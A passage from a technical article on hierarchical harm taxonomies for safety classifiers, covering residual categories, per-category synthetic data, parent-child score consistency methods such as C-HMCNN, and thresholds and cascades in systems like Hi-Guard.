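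If masking removes all of a category's negatives but keeps its positives, the model can bring that part of the loss close to zero by always predicting that category. Each child category therefore needs some requests that a person has checked and marked as not belonging to it. The residual cases are good candidates.

Masking also works better for labels that nobody has judged than for labels on which judges disagree. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use graded labels to handle disagreement in *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset for training safety classifiers on images and conversations about them. They ran three existing safety classifiers on each request and sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels. On data that already had safe-or-unsafe labels, the share of unsafe requests was 2.7% at the lowest level, 55.8% in the middle and 96.5% at the top. Disputed requests stay in the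 training set without being labelled fully safe or fully unsafe. But if all three classifiers miss a harmful request, such as one involving a new scheme, it goes to the lowest level as unanimously safe.

### Examples written one category at a time

Many developers now have a language model write examples for each category instead of waiting for users to supply them. The taxonomy then determines what the training set contains as well as how its items are labelled.

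Stepanov and Smechov generated 30 unsafe prompts for every category in the taxonomy of their classifier family, Opir. The taxonomy has 996 categories across three levels, so they had 29,880 prompts before adding harder variants, translations and material from other datasets. The amount of starting data for a broad harm depends on how finely the designers divided it, not on how frequent or severe it is. Biological, medical and environmental harm has 200 categories, counting the top one, so it gets 6,000 prompts, while violence and physical harm has 36 and gets 1,080.

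Generating prompts for the parent categories too gives residual cases a chance of appearing in the training data. For the small fraud taxonomy, this would mean 30 prompts for each of the three children and 30 for "fraud" itself. But a language model asked only for prompts about fraud may write mostly about phishing. *HaloGuard 1.0* says that broad instructions in general collapse into a few typical cases, and concludes that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution".

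Its developers therefore wrote the taxonomy before any of the synthetic data, then generated the data separately for each subcategory. Within a subcategory, prompts vary in framing (a direct request, a roleplay or a hypothetical), in what they ask for (an overview, steps or technical detail) and in format (prose, a list, or questions and answers). Combining these options gives 27 versions of each subcategory. Training a phishing detector on all 27 makes it harder to fool with unusual phrasing, but they are all about phishing, so none asks for an appeal on behalf of a fake charity.

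Wang and colleagues collected images in a similar way. They started with about 238 million images from the web and from image generators, and divided 15 broad harm categories into 55 narrower classes. Language models wrote keywords and more than 150 scene descriptions for each class. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compared every image with all of these texts. The researchers kept an image only if its best match scored above 0.3, and assigned it only the best-matching class even if several passed the threshold. The released labels are the 15 broad categories, while the narrow classes remain in the construction records.

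Someone who downloads the dataset and trains on a broad category is therefore training, in effect, on the images that resembled its narrow classes. A harmful image that matched none of the 55 classes is missing from the dataset, whereas under a closed annotation list it would have been mislabelled. Human reviewers checked 4,500 images, requests and responses and found 94.3% correct, but they saw only retained items, so this figure doesn't measure what the filter removed.

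A finer taxonomy reduces this problem. HaloGuard's 2,416 subcategories under harmful policies leave far fewer gaps than the three children of fraud in the example. A model may also generalise from listed harms to unlisted ones. HaloGuard's smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven outside benchmarks, which suggests that what it learned from generated prompts carries over to prompts its developers didn't generate. But the average doesn't isolate harms missing from the taxonomy. The developers had also used real prompts from the training portions of some of these benchmarks as style examples.

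The HaloGuard paper's error analysis also shows how a taxonomy's gaps can go unnoticed. The paper reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent mistakes against HaloGuard's own written policy and judged 77% of the apparent missed harms to be labelling errors in the benchmarks. After this correction, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. The examples are convincing. One benchmark had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But a reviewer using the same procedure would also excuse a miss on a real harm that the policy omits. HaloGuard's catch-all policy makes this less likely, if reviewers apply it generously.

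### Adding residual cases on purpose

If a developer generates 100 prompts for each of the three kinds of fraud, the training set has 300 examples of fraud and no residual cases, while a fifth of the fraud in the example's traffic is residual. Adding 75 residual prompts would restore that share, and these could include 25 each for fake invoices, fake charities and inflated insurance claims. Each one is a positive for fraud and a known negative for the three children, so it trains the parent detector to flag fraud outside the three listed kinds and the child detectors not to flag it.

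HaloGuard's developers took a step in this direction by handcrafting records for cases that generation from the taxonomy didn't reach. They list requests framed through a persona, harmless fiction that the model wrongly flagged, and cases near a policy boundary. These mostly concern how a request is presented, not kinds of harm missing from the taxonomy.

Residual prompts need harmless counterparts too. If every invoice in the training set is fake, the model may learn to flag invoices. An early version of HaloGuard had this problem with languages because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers partly fixed this by translating harmless prompts too. A set of fake-invoice requests should likewise come with requests for help writing real invoices and spotting forged ones.

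Residual cases that nobody has thought of are harder to find. A language model can write fraud prompts that avoid the three listed kinds, but it will probably return to a few familiar schemes, for the same reason it does when given a broad instruction. A random sample of real requests doesn't have this bias, and annotators need only answer whether each request is fraud. But if one request in 1,000 is fraud and a fifth of fraud is residual, they have to read about 5,000 requests to find one residual case.

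Reviewing only requests that score high for fraud and low for every child category takes much less labeling, but it misses schemes that the fraud classifier doesn't score highly. An operator could get most of its residual examples this way and still label a small random sample, where a fraudulent request that the classifier scores near zero is as likely to appear as any other request.

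## Models whose parent and child scores agree

The simplest way to train on these labels is to give every category its own score and leave the taxonomy out of the model. Opir, the family of safety classifiers from Stepanov and Smechov, scores its labels independently. Such a model can score a request 0.8 for phishing and 0.3 for fraud, the parent category. A threshold of 0.5 would then label the request as phishing but not as fraud.

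Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, measured how often independent scores disagree. They trained separate classifiers for 2,931 Gene Ontology terms, converted the outputs to probabilities and applied them to 2,000 mouse proteins. In 11% of the 8.83 million parent-child pairs, the child scored higher than the parent. Most of the gaps were small, but 4,645 were larger than 0.5, an average of more than two per protein.

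Their example of a single protein shows that either the parent score or the child score can be wrong. The classifiers missed two broad functions, "catalytic activity" and "transferase activity", but correctly predicted four narrower functions with high confidence. They also wrongly predicted "protein homodimerization activity" while correctly rejecting both of its parents with high confidence.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, distinguish between scoring a child above its parent and flagging a child without its parent. Whether the first leads to the second depends on the threshold. If a model scores phishing at 0.8 and its parent, fraud, at 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 flags both, but a threshold of 0.7 flags only phishing.

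### Lowering the child or raising the parent

A developer can repair the scores after the model has produced them, either by lowering phishing to 0.3 or by raising fraud to 0.8. Lowering the phishing score doesn't change the fraud score, so it can't improve recall for fraud, and it removes correct phishing labels when the fraud score is the wrong one. At a fixed threshold, raising the fraud score can only add fraud flags, so it never reduces recall for fraud.

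In the earlier example of a hundred fraud requests, the child detectors catch 72 of the 80 listed cases. Suppose fraud's own score catches 60 of those 72, four of the eight that the child detectors miss, and 14 of the 20 residual cases. Lowering the child scores leaves parent recall at 78% and removes the correct child label from 12 requests. Raising the parent score increases parent recall to 90%. If the fraud score flags 20 harmless requests and the child detectors flag eight other harmless ones, raising the parent score also reduces precision for fraud from 80% to 76%.

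All 12 extra cases are listed ones. If a fake invoice scores 0.3 for fraud and less for every child category, its scores don't violate the hierarchy, so there is nothing to repair. Obozinski and colleagues ran into the same limit with their example protein. The classifiers missed a third function, which had no children among the terms, and no method of reconciling scores could have corrected that error.

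More elaborate repairs use several scores at once. Isotonic regression finds the consistent set of scores closest to the original ones, measured by the sum of squared changes. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction*, a review of the field, also gives formulas for two repairs called "And" and "Or", which treat the scores as independent probabilities. "And" multiplies a category's score by those of all its ancestors. "Or" calculates the chance that at least one category in the parent's branch applies:

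fraud = 1 − (1 − fraud) × (1 − phishing) × (1 − investment fraud) × (1 − identity theft)

The table shows the result of applying each repair to two requests. The phishing request starts with scores of 0.3 for fraud, 0.8 for phishing and 0.1 for each of the other children. The fake invoice request starts with 0.3 for fraud, 0.2 for phishing, 0.2 for investment fraud and 0.1 for identity theft.

| Repair | Phishing request: fraud | Phishing request: phishing | Fake invoice: fraud | Fake invoice: phishing |
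|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lower the child | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Raise the parent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "And" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| "Or" | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Only "Or" gives the fake invoice a score above a threshold of 0.5, because it combines several weak signals. That looks useful for residual cases, but it also raises the parent score of harmless requests, and the effect grows with the number of children. In a branch with 50 categories, a harmless message that scores 0.02 in each would score 0.64 for the parent.

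Obozinski and colleagues compared 11 repairs by their precision at fixed levels of recall, from 1% to 80%. Raising the parent was among the weaker methods when they averaged the results over terms. Isotonic regression was the most reliable and outperformed the unrepaired scores in all but four of 360 comparisons. Obozinski and colleagues explain that repairs combine the confidence of many classifiers, and that confidence is harder to estimate than a rough yes or no. Taking the maximum is especially risky because one overconfident child is enough to raise the parent's score.

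This result matters for an operator with a limited number of reviewers. If raising parent scores produces too many false alarms, the operator may have to increase the fraud threshold. The first true cases missed could then be residual ones, which have no high child score to raise their parent score. However, the comparison left out terms with more than 300 proteins, so it is weak evidence about the broadest categories.

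The review also describes a repair that lets the operator choose how far the children can move the parent. It averages the parent's own score with the scores of any flagged children:

parent = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × average score of flagged children

The phishing request gets a fraud score of 0.55 when *w* is 0.5 and 0.40 when *w* is 0.8. At 0.40, the system rejects the fraud label and removes the phishing flag too. Raising *w* tends to increase precision and reduce recall. A residual case with no flagged child keeps its original fraud score at either setting.

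### Building the maximum into the network

A network that learns before the repair takes place has no chance to adapt to it. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore built the repair into their model, C-HMCNN (coherent hierarchical multi-label classification neural network). The network first computes a raw score for every category. A final layer then gives each category the highest raw score among itself and all its descendants:

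fraud output = max(fraud, phishing, investment fraud, identity theft)

A parent's output can never be lower than a child's, whatever the raw scores are. The rule also works for a category with two parents. If identity theft is under both fraud and privacy, a raw score of 0.8 for identity theft makes both parents' outputs at least 0.8.

This layer causes problems during training, which show up in residual cases. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz demonstrate this with two abstract classes, and their numbers can be applied to a request for a fake invoice. Suppose that phishing is the only child of fraud, and that the request's raw scores are 0.3 for phishing and 0.1 for fraud. The request is fraud but not phishing, yet the final layer outputs 0.3 for both.

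With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss is

−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3)

The first term penalises the phishing output for being too high, and the second penalises the fraud output for being too low. But the fraud output is a copy of the phishing score, so both terms act on phishing. Training raises a score when its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that score, is negative. The gradient is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, for phishing and 0 for fraud. Training therefore raises the phishing score of a request that isn't phishing and does nothing to correct the fraud score.

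C-HMCNN uses a different loss. When the correct label for a parent is "yes", only categories whose own label is "yes" count towards the parent's maximum. Phishing drops out, the raw fraud score takes its place, and the loss becomes

−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.1)

| | Phishing | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correct label | no | yes |
| Gradient with ordinary cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0 |
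| Gradient with C-HMCNN's loss | 1.4 | −10 |

Training now lowers the phishing score and raises the fraud score sharply.

With the ordinary loss, the phishing score would keep rising until it reached 0.5, where the two terms cancel out. The network might then flag the fake invoice as fraud, but only because it had learned to treat the invoice as phishing. Deeper taxonomies make this worse. A wrong category's score rises to 0.67 if it has two correct ancestors with lower scores, and to 0.91 if it has ten.

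C-HMCNN's loss treats listed cases differently. If a real phishing request has raw scores of 0.6 for phishing and 0.4 for fraud, both parts of the loss raise the phishing score, and the raw fraud score again has a gradient of 0. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegation, because the network's prediction for the parent comes from one of its children. The raw fraud score can then specialise in cases the children don't cover.

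Delegation can reduce completeness. If every fraud example in the training set has a child label, the network can reduce the loss through the child scores alone, and the fraud output may differ little from that of the children-only system. The verified residual cases described earlier force the network to learn a raw fraud score that adds information beyond the child scores.

### When a separate detector for "other fraud" works

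Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also tested their idea on points in a square. The child category was a small rectangle, and the parent category was that rectangle plus a larger one. Points only in the larger rectangle were therefore residual cases.

"Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks" compares C-HMCNN with two simple networks. The first scores the child and the parent separately, then lowers the child's score to match the parent's if the child's is higher. The second scores the child and "parent but not child", and uses the higher of the two as the parent's score. In a harm taxonomy, the "parent but not child" output corresponds to a detector for "other fraud".

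The network with a parent output did better when the small rectangle lay inside the large one, while the network with the residual output did better when the rectangles were apart. C-HMCNN did well in all nine positions tested. It delegated none of the child's points when the small rectangle was inside, all of them when the rectangles were apart, and 85% when they partly overlapped.

By analogy, a single fraud detector should work well for residual schemes that resemble the listed ones, such as a fake invoice that reads like a phishing e-mail. Schemes that look quite different, such as an inflated insurance claim, should suit a separate detector. A developer rarely knows in advance which kind will appear, so a model that can learn either arrangement is preferable. However, the rectangles are far simpler than text, and all the residual points came from a region the network had seen in training.

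Their longer paper from 2021 extends the method to rules that include "not". Its example from radiology is that an image showing the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, must show the lower abdomen. A similar rule could assign a residual label automatically:

fraud, not phishing, not investment fraud, not identity theft → other fraud

A rule like this needs no trained detector for "other fraud", but any mistake in the other scores carries over to the label. The rule would apply the label to all 38 requests in the earlier review queue, though only 14 are residual cases. It would also apply it to vague requests, which belong under "unspecified fraud". The label is therefore better for choosing requests to review than for drawing conclusions about what users are doing.

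### How well C-HMCNN performs

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz compared C-HMCNN with four existing systems on 20 datasets. Sixteen were about gene functions, two contained medical images, one contained images of microalgae, and one contained e-mails from the energy company Enron. They scored each system from 0 to 1 by the area under its precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. C-HMCNN had the best result on 17 of the 20 datasets.

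Many of C-HMCNN's margins over its closest competitor were small, such as 0.255 to 0.252 on one of the gene datasets. The gain was larger on the Enron e-mails, the only text in the collection, where C-HMCNN scored 0.756 and the next system 0.724.

To find out which part of the model helped, they removed the parts one at a time on eight of the gene datasets. The averages calculated from their results are:

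| Version | Average area |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, child lowered afterwards | 0.225 |
| Maximum layer, ordinary loss | 0.237 |
| Maximum layer, special loss | 0.241 |

The maximum layer accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The special loss helped on all eight datasets, but only slightly on average. It may still matter for residual cases, because the two losses differ only when a category with a negative label outscores a parent with a positive one, and averaging over all categories and items dilutes the effect.

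These results seem to conflict with those of Obozinski and colleagues, who found that raising the parent's score often lowered precision. Training may explain the difference. If a harmless request has a raw score of 0.6 for phishing and 0.2 for fraud, C-HMCNN counts the phishing error twice, once for phishing and once for fraud. Training therefore does the most to lower the child scores that would cause a false alarm at the parent, which a repair added after training does not do.

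C-HMCNN is still in use. *GHiML* (Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classifying seafloor images, calls it the predominant framework for classification under a hierarchy constraint. The paper uses it as the output stage of every model compared on those images, so that any difference comes from the other components. *Improving Detection of Rare Nodes in Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning* (Xu, 2026) calls it "robust and competitive". The two papers share a first author and several other researchers, so they count as one endorsement.

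The maximum layer makes parent and child scores agree, but developers still have to choose compatible thresholds. The models in *GHiML* use a separate threshold for each category, which could flag a child without its parent. If fraud and its child phishing both score 0.6, thresholds of 0.7 for fraud and 0.5 for phishing flag only phishing. Xu and colleagues therefore never let a parent's threshold exceed that of any descendant.

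Consistent scores can also be inaccurate. On a seafloor taxonomy with 293 categories of living things, the image-only model in *GHiML* had an average F1 of 14.3 out of 100, and the best version reached 17.8. Xu points out that models do not predict most categories in common benchmarks, largely because the deeper categories have few examples.

Xu's remedy is to give positive labels of rare categories more weight in the loss, which raised recall as much as fivefold on benchmark datasets. In a harm taxonomy, this can underweight rare harms that have no subcategory of their own. A request for identity theft carries a rare label and gets a large weight, but a request for a fake invoice carries only the common label "fraud" and gets close to the minimum weight, even if fake invoices are rarer. A developer who uses this method could give extra weight to cases verified to belong to a category but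 to none of its subcategories.

### Multiplying probabilities down the path

Another way to guarantee consistency is to estimate the probability of each child category given that its parent applies. For example, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraud, and the probability that it is phishing if it is fraud. The product of the two is the probability of phishing, which can't exceed the probability of fraud because no probability exceeds 1.

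Plaud and colleagues use two versions of this idea. The conditional softmax makes the children of each parent compete, so that their conditional probabilities add up to 1. The conditional sigmoid gives each child its own yes-or-no probability, and these can add up to any amount. Here is how each might score a fake invoice whose probability of fraud is 0.9:

| Category | Softmax, given fraud | Softmax, final | Sigmoid, given fraud | Sigmoid, final |
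|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Investment fraud | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Identity theft | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The softmax has to divide the whole 0.9 among the three children, although none of them fits. Phishing scores 0.54 and is falsely flagged. The fraud score is still right, so the error at this stage is in the child label.

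Training is the bigger problem because the softmax loss that Plaud and colleagues use assumes that each text ends at a leaf, and a request for a fake invoice has no leaf. A developer could stop the calculation at fraud, but then the request wouldn't help train the child scores. Leaving out such requests would be worse, because the fraud score would lose its examples of fraud that fit none of the three existing children. Adding "other specified fraud" as a fourth child solves both problems because the model can assign the probability to that leaf.

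The softmax also needs a harmless category at the top level. Without one, the probabilities of the top-level harms would add up to 1 even for a question about the weather. The softmax also can't give high scores to two siblings at once, such as phishing and investment fraud, even when an e-mail is both.

The conditional sigmoid avoids these difficulties and suits residual cases better, because fraud can score high while all its children score low. Under the masked loss described earlier, however, a fake invoice trains the child scores only if the developer adds the negative labels that an annotator has checked.

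Unlike in C-HMCNN, the fraud score in both versions is trained directly on every fraud example, listed or residual. The drawback is that a high child score can't raise a low parent score. If fraud scores 0.3, even a conditional probability of 0.99 for phishing gives phishing a final score of only about 0.30. Multiplying the scores therefore has the same effect as the repair that lowers the child. An operator could still use the conditional score as a warning sign, but it means little on its own because the child scores are never trained on harmless requests.

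Plaud and colleagues compared both versions with independent scores and with several models, including HiTIN and HGCLR, that process the taxonomy in a separate component. All of them use BERT, a language model from Google, to process the text. The table gives the area under a precision-recall curve that also credits correct ancestors, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Wikipedia articles, 1,186 categories | Scientific abstracts, 141 | News, 103 | Book blurbs, 146 |
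|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 89.2 | 89.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Conditional softmax | 90.9 | 88.8 | not used | not used |
| Conditional sigmoid | 90.4 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| HiTIN | 90.7 | 88.9 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| HGCLR | 88.4 | 89.2 | 93.3 | 89.8 |

The conditional models had a clear advantage over independent scores only on the Wikipedia articles, whose taxonomy has six levels and many rare categories. Weighting every category equally, Plaud and colleagues found an average F1 on these articles of 45.6 for independent scores, 51.7 for HiTIN, 52.3 for the conditional sigmoid and 53.8 for the conditional softmax. When they cut the taxonomy to two levels, independent scores, the conditional softmax and HiTIN performed almost equally well.

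Most harm taxonomies have only one or two levels, so developers shouldn't expect any of these models to improve accuracy much. A better reason to choose between them is how they handle residual cases, which are texts that fit a parent category but none of its children. The comparison is of limited help here because every Wikipedia article and scientific abstract in it belongs to exactly one leaf, so the softmax was never tested on a residual case.

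### Encouraging agreement without guaranteeing it

Some models use the taxonomy during training but don't force the final scores to agree. One is HCAL, an image classifier that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Hierarchy-Consistent Learning and Adaptive Loss Balancing for Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification*. It learns a typical point, or prototype, for every category at every level, and assigns an image to the nearest prototype at each level. To connect the levels, it builds a parent category's features by averaging those of its children. During training, it also gives more weight to whichever level currently has the larger loss.

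Jiang and colleagues measure consistency with a hierarchical violation rate, which counts predictions whose coarse category isn't the parent of the fine one. Their printed formula also divides by the number of parent-child links in the taxonomy. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images with 100 fine categories, this extra division would cap the rate at 1%. The published rates are well above 1%, so they appear to be just the share of predictions that violate the hierarchy.

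| Dataset | HCAL | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Aircraft | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Classroom behaviour | 1.1% | 1.4% |

HCAL had the lowest violation rate each time, but the improvement was modest, and one in ten aircraft predictions was still inconsistent. C-HMCNN's maximum layer or a repair step afterwards would guarantee that no prediction violates the hierarchy constraint.

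HCAL is also a poor fit for residual cases. It always chooses one category at each level, so it would have to label a fake invoice as phishing, investment fraud or identity theft. It might also get the parent category wrong. After training, the parent prototypes sat at the centre of their children's clusters, which makes sense if the children make up the whole category. But an appeal for a fake charity could be far from the centre of the three listed frauds and closer to another category's prototype. The image datasets can't show how often this would happen, because every image in them has a label at each level.

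*Path-Level Structural and Semantic Alignment for Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Classification* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds two training objectives to an ordinary text classifier with independent scores. One brings the model's representation of a document closer to the full path of each correct label, such as "fraud, phishing", and gives partial credit to nearby paths. The other brings it closer to a description, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, of how the document fits that path. Both objectives are used only during training, so the finished classifier needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

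These additions raised the classifier's F1 from 86.5 to 88.2 on scientific abstracts, from 81.4 to 82.4 on book blurbs and from 81.8 to 82.5 on news articles. But the model still predicts each label independently, and Wang and colleagues state that its labels may violate the hierarchy. An operator who wants both the higher accuracy and labels that always follow the hierarchy can raise the parents' scores afterwards, though Obozinski and colleagues found that this can lower precision.

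The path objective also has a gap for residual cases, because Wang and colleagues define paths only for labels that have a parent. If fraud is at the top of the taxonomy, a fake invoice labelled only "fraud" has no path, so neither of the new objectives applies to it. It would get only the ordinary loss, while a phishing request would get the additional training signal. Placing an artificial category such as "all requests" above fraud would give the invoice a path. Phishing would then be a nearby path and receive partial credit, which may help the model recognise the invoice as fraud but could also make the invoice harder to tell from phishing.

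## From scores to decisions: thresholds, cascades and stopping early

Before a system can act on a fraud score of 0.6, an operator has to decide what score is high enough. The operator can set each category's threshold separately in a flat list of harms, but parent and child thresholds in a hierarchy need to be chosen together. A bad combination can flag a child category without its parent, even if the model was built to keep their scores consistent.

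### Thresholds at each level

Suppose a broad category has ten children, and the system flags the parent whenever it flags any child. Each child detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the parent's false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

With 50 children, the parent's false-alarm rate would be about 40%. Real detectors share some of their mistakes. For example, a bank's genuine security notice may trigger the detectors for both phishing and identity theft, which gives the parent one false alarm instead of two. With ten detectors, the parent's rate would be 1% if they all erred on exactly the same requests and 10% if no two erred on the same request, so the rate under independence is close to the worst case.

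These rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are fraud, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 9.6% produces about 9,600. To bring the parent's rate back to 1%, the operator would have to cut each child's rate to about 0.1% by raising the child thresholds, which lowers recall for the listed harms.

An operator may also want different thresholds because the levels lead to different actions. A fraud flag that only sends a request to a reviewer can have a low threshold, while a phishing flag that suspends the user's account should have a high one. This arrangement suits residual cases, which only the fraud score can flag, and it keeps the parent's threshold below the child's, as Xu and colleagues require.

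An operator with too many false alarms might instead raise only the fraud threshold, say to 0.7. A request can then get the phishing label without the fraud label, even though its scores are consistent with the hierarchy.

The obvious repair is to add the fraud label to every request that has a child label. A request labelled as phishing then counts as fraud even when its fraud score is below the new threshold, but a fake invoice that scores 0.6 for fraud and low for every child is still missed. The higher threshold therefore affects only requests that no child detector flags. In the earlier system, the child detectors catch 72 fraud requests and the fraud score adds 14 residual ones. If raising the fraud threshold cuts those 14 to 8, parent recall drops from 86% to 80%, and all six lost cases are residual.

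Operators often choose a threshold by finding the score that catches a target share of labelled examples, so the result depends on which examples they use. In a set of 80 listed fraud requests and 20 residual ones, a threshold might catch 95% of the listed requests but only 60% of the residual ones, for a true parent recall of 88%. If the labelled examples include only listed fraud, the operator will believe that parent recall is 95%. Verified residual cases therefore belong in the data for setting thresholds as well as in the training data, with their recall reported separately.

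### How errors accumulate in a cascade

In a top-down cascade, the system first makes a broad decision, which determines whether it makes a finer one. The main advantage is efficiency. According to OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that judges content against a written policy, such a model takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal version should assess.

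Any harmful request that the broad stage misses is lost to the stages after it. Suppose the broad stage has 95% recall, and the fine stage gives the right label to 90% of the harmful requests it receives. The share of all harmful requests that end up with the right fine label is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Adding stages to a chain reduces the share of requests that end up with every label correct. With four stages that are each right 95% of the time, that share is about 81%.

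Recall for the broad category can stay at 95%, but only if the fine stage can't cancel the broad flag. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful requests if the fine stage answers "none of these" whenever it fails to find the right label:

| Result | "None of these" cancels the flag | "None of these" leaves the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Right fine label | 855 | 855 |
| Broad flag only | 0 | 95 |
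| No flag | 145 | 50 |

Cancelling lowers recall most for residual cases, because "none of these" is the right answer for them. Of the 100 fraud requests in the running example, a broad stage with 95% recall for both kinds would send 76 listed cases and 19 residual ones to the fine stage. A perfect fine stage would label all 76 correctly and answer "none of these" for the 19. If that answer cancels the flag, parent recall falls from 95% to 76%.

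The fine stage has to be able to cancel flags, since part of its purpose is to clear harmless requests that the broad stage flagged by mistake. It needs two separate negative answers, "fraud, but none of the listed kinds" and "not fraud", and training examples of both. If it is trained only on phishing, investment fraud and identity theft, its training data will include neither fake invoices nor genuine bank notices, but it will receive both in use.

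### Hi-Guard, a moderation cascade with four-level labels

*Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Hi-Guard, a cascade for moderating posts that combine images and text on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Hi-Guard handles the difficult posts that remain after keyword matching and specialised detectors. About 20% of these posts break the platform's rules.

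Hi-Guard has two stages. A 2-billion-parameter model first classifies each post as safe or risky. Risky posts go to a 7-billion-parameter model, which is given the platform's rules along with the post. It writes out its reasoning and assigns a path through four levels (domain, topic, subtype and behaviour), such as "Violence and Abuse, Animal Harm, Abuse Acts, Cat Abuse". The larger model can also output "No Risk", which overrides the smaller model's classification.

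The model must answer with a full path or "No Risk". If a post shows cruelty to an animal in a form that no behaviour category describes, the model can't stop at "Animal Harm" and has to choose either a wrong behaviour or "No Risk". A wrong behaviour at least leaves the broader labels right, whereas "No Risk" removes all of them.

Li and colleagues trained the smaller model on 20,000 risky and 8,000 safe posts, and the larger one on 20,000 risky and 4,000 safe posts. The larger model's training data covered 20 classes. They tested the system on 10,000 posts from those classes, and on another 7,000 posts from 14 classes absent from the training data. In both tests, 80% of the posts were safe.

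#### A reward that penalises near misses

The larger model learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote four answers for each post, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The ordinary reward for such a task is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. Li and colleagues replaced it with a reward that scores each level of the path and averages the results:

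reward = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄) / 4

At level *l*, *r* is 1 if the label is right, −2^(*l*−1) if it is a sibling of the right label, and 0 if it is unrelated. The penalty for choosing a sibling is therefore 1 at the top level, then 2, 4 and 8 at the levels below. After the first wrong label in a path, all later labels are unrelated and score 0. The model gets a separate point for using the required format.

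| Answer | Reward, without the format point |
|---|---|
| All four levels right | 1.00 |
| Wrong domain | −0.25 |
| Right domain, wrong topic | −0.25 |
| First two levels right, wrong subtype | −0.50 |
| First three levels right, wrong behaviour | −1.25 |
| Risky post judged safe, or safe post judged risky | −1.25 |

Li and colleagues chose these penalties because moderation models often confuse closely related categories, such as two rules about how minors dress. The penalties serve that purpose but are poorly suited to completeness. If the right answer is "Cat Abuse", choosing another behaviour under "Abuse Acts" carries five times the penalty of choosing the wrong domain, even though the first three labels are right. It also carries the same penalty as labelling the post "No Risk". An operator that acts mainly on the broad label would want a much larger penalty for a false "No Risk" than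 for the wrong behaviour.

#### What each component added

The most useful part of the paper for hierarchy design is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes components one at a time. Li and colleagues started with a model that chose from a flat list of labels, added the platform's rules to its instructions, replaced the flat labels with four-level paths, and finally added the new reward. They did this for the larger model alone and for the two-stage cascade. The table starts after the rules were added. Precision and recall are percentages averaged over the risky categories.

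| System and test | Precision, flat labels | Precision, paths | Precision, paths and new reward | Recall, flat labels | Recall, paths | Recall, paths and new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, trained classes | 47.8 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 79.4 |
| One stage, new classes | 38.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Two stages, trained classes | 55.9 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 80.5 |
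| Two stages, new classes | 44.1 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 59.4 |

In all four comparisons, replacing flat labels with paths raised precision and overall accuracy but lowered recall by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The new reward then raised recall by 2.7 to 6.3 points and slightly lowered precision. Choosing labels from the top down was therefore worthwhile on balance, though a developer who added the hierarchy and looked only at accuracy would have missed a small loss of recall.

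The new reward may have raised recall by making "No Risk" a worse guess. Suppose the model gives a post a 60% chance of being risky and, if it is risky, gives its best path a 50% chance of being right. Under the ordinary reward, "No Risk" earns 0.40 on average and the path earns 0.30, so the model learns to answer "No Risk". Under the new reward, "No Risk" averages −0.35, assuming that a correct "No Risk" still earns 1. The path averages −0.28 if its mistakes are in the domain or topic, which makes it the better choice. If its mistakes are all in the final level, it averages −0.58 and "No Risk" is better again. The penalty for these near misses therefore works against the gain in recall, and a milder one might have raised recall further.

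These recall figures are for individual categories, so a post filed under the wrong behaviour counts as a miss for the right one. Recall for the broad domains must be at least as high, but Li and colleagues don't report it. The drop in recall after the switch to paths could mean that the model cleared more harmful posts or just that it misfiled more of them. Only the first would make the broad domains less complete.

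Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret because 80% of the test posts were safe, so a system that always answered "No Risk" would be 80% accurate. Hi-Guard reached 84.1% on the new classes. The same 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary supervised training reached 72.0%, which is worse than always answering "No Risk", although its recall was 49.1%.

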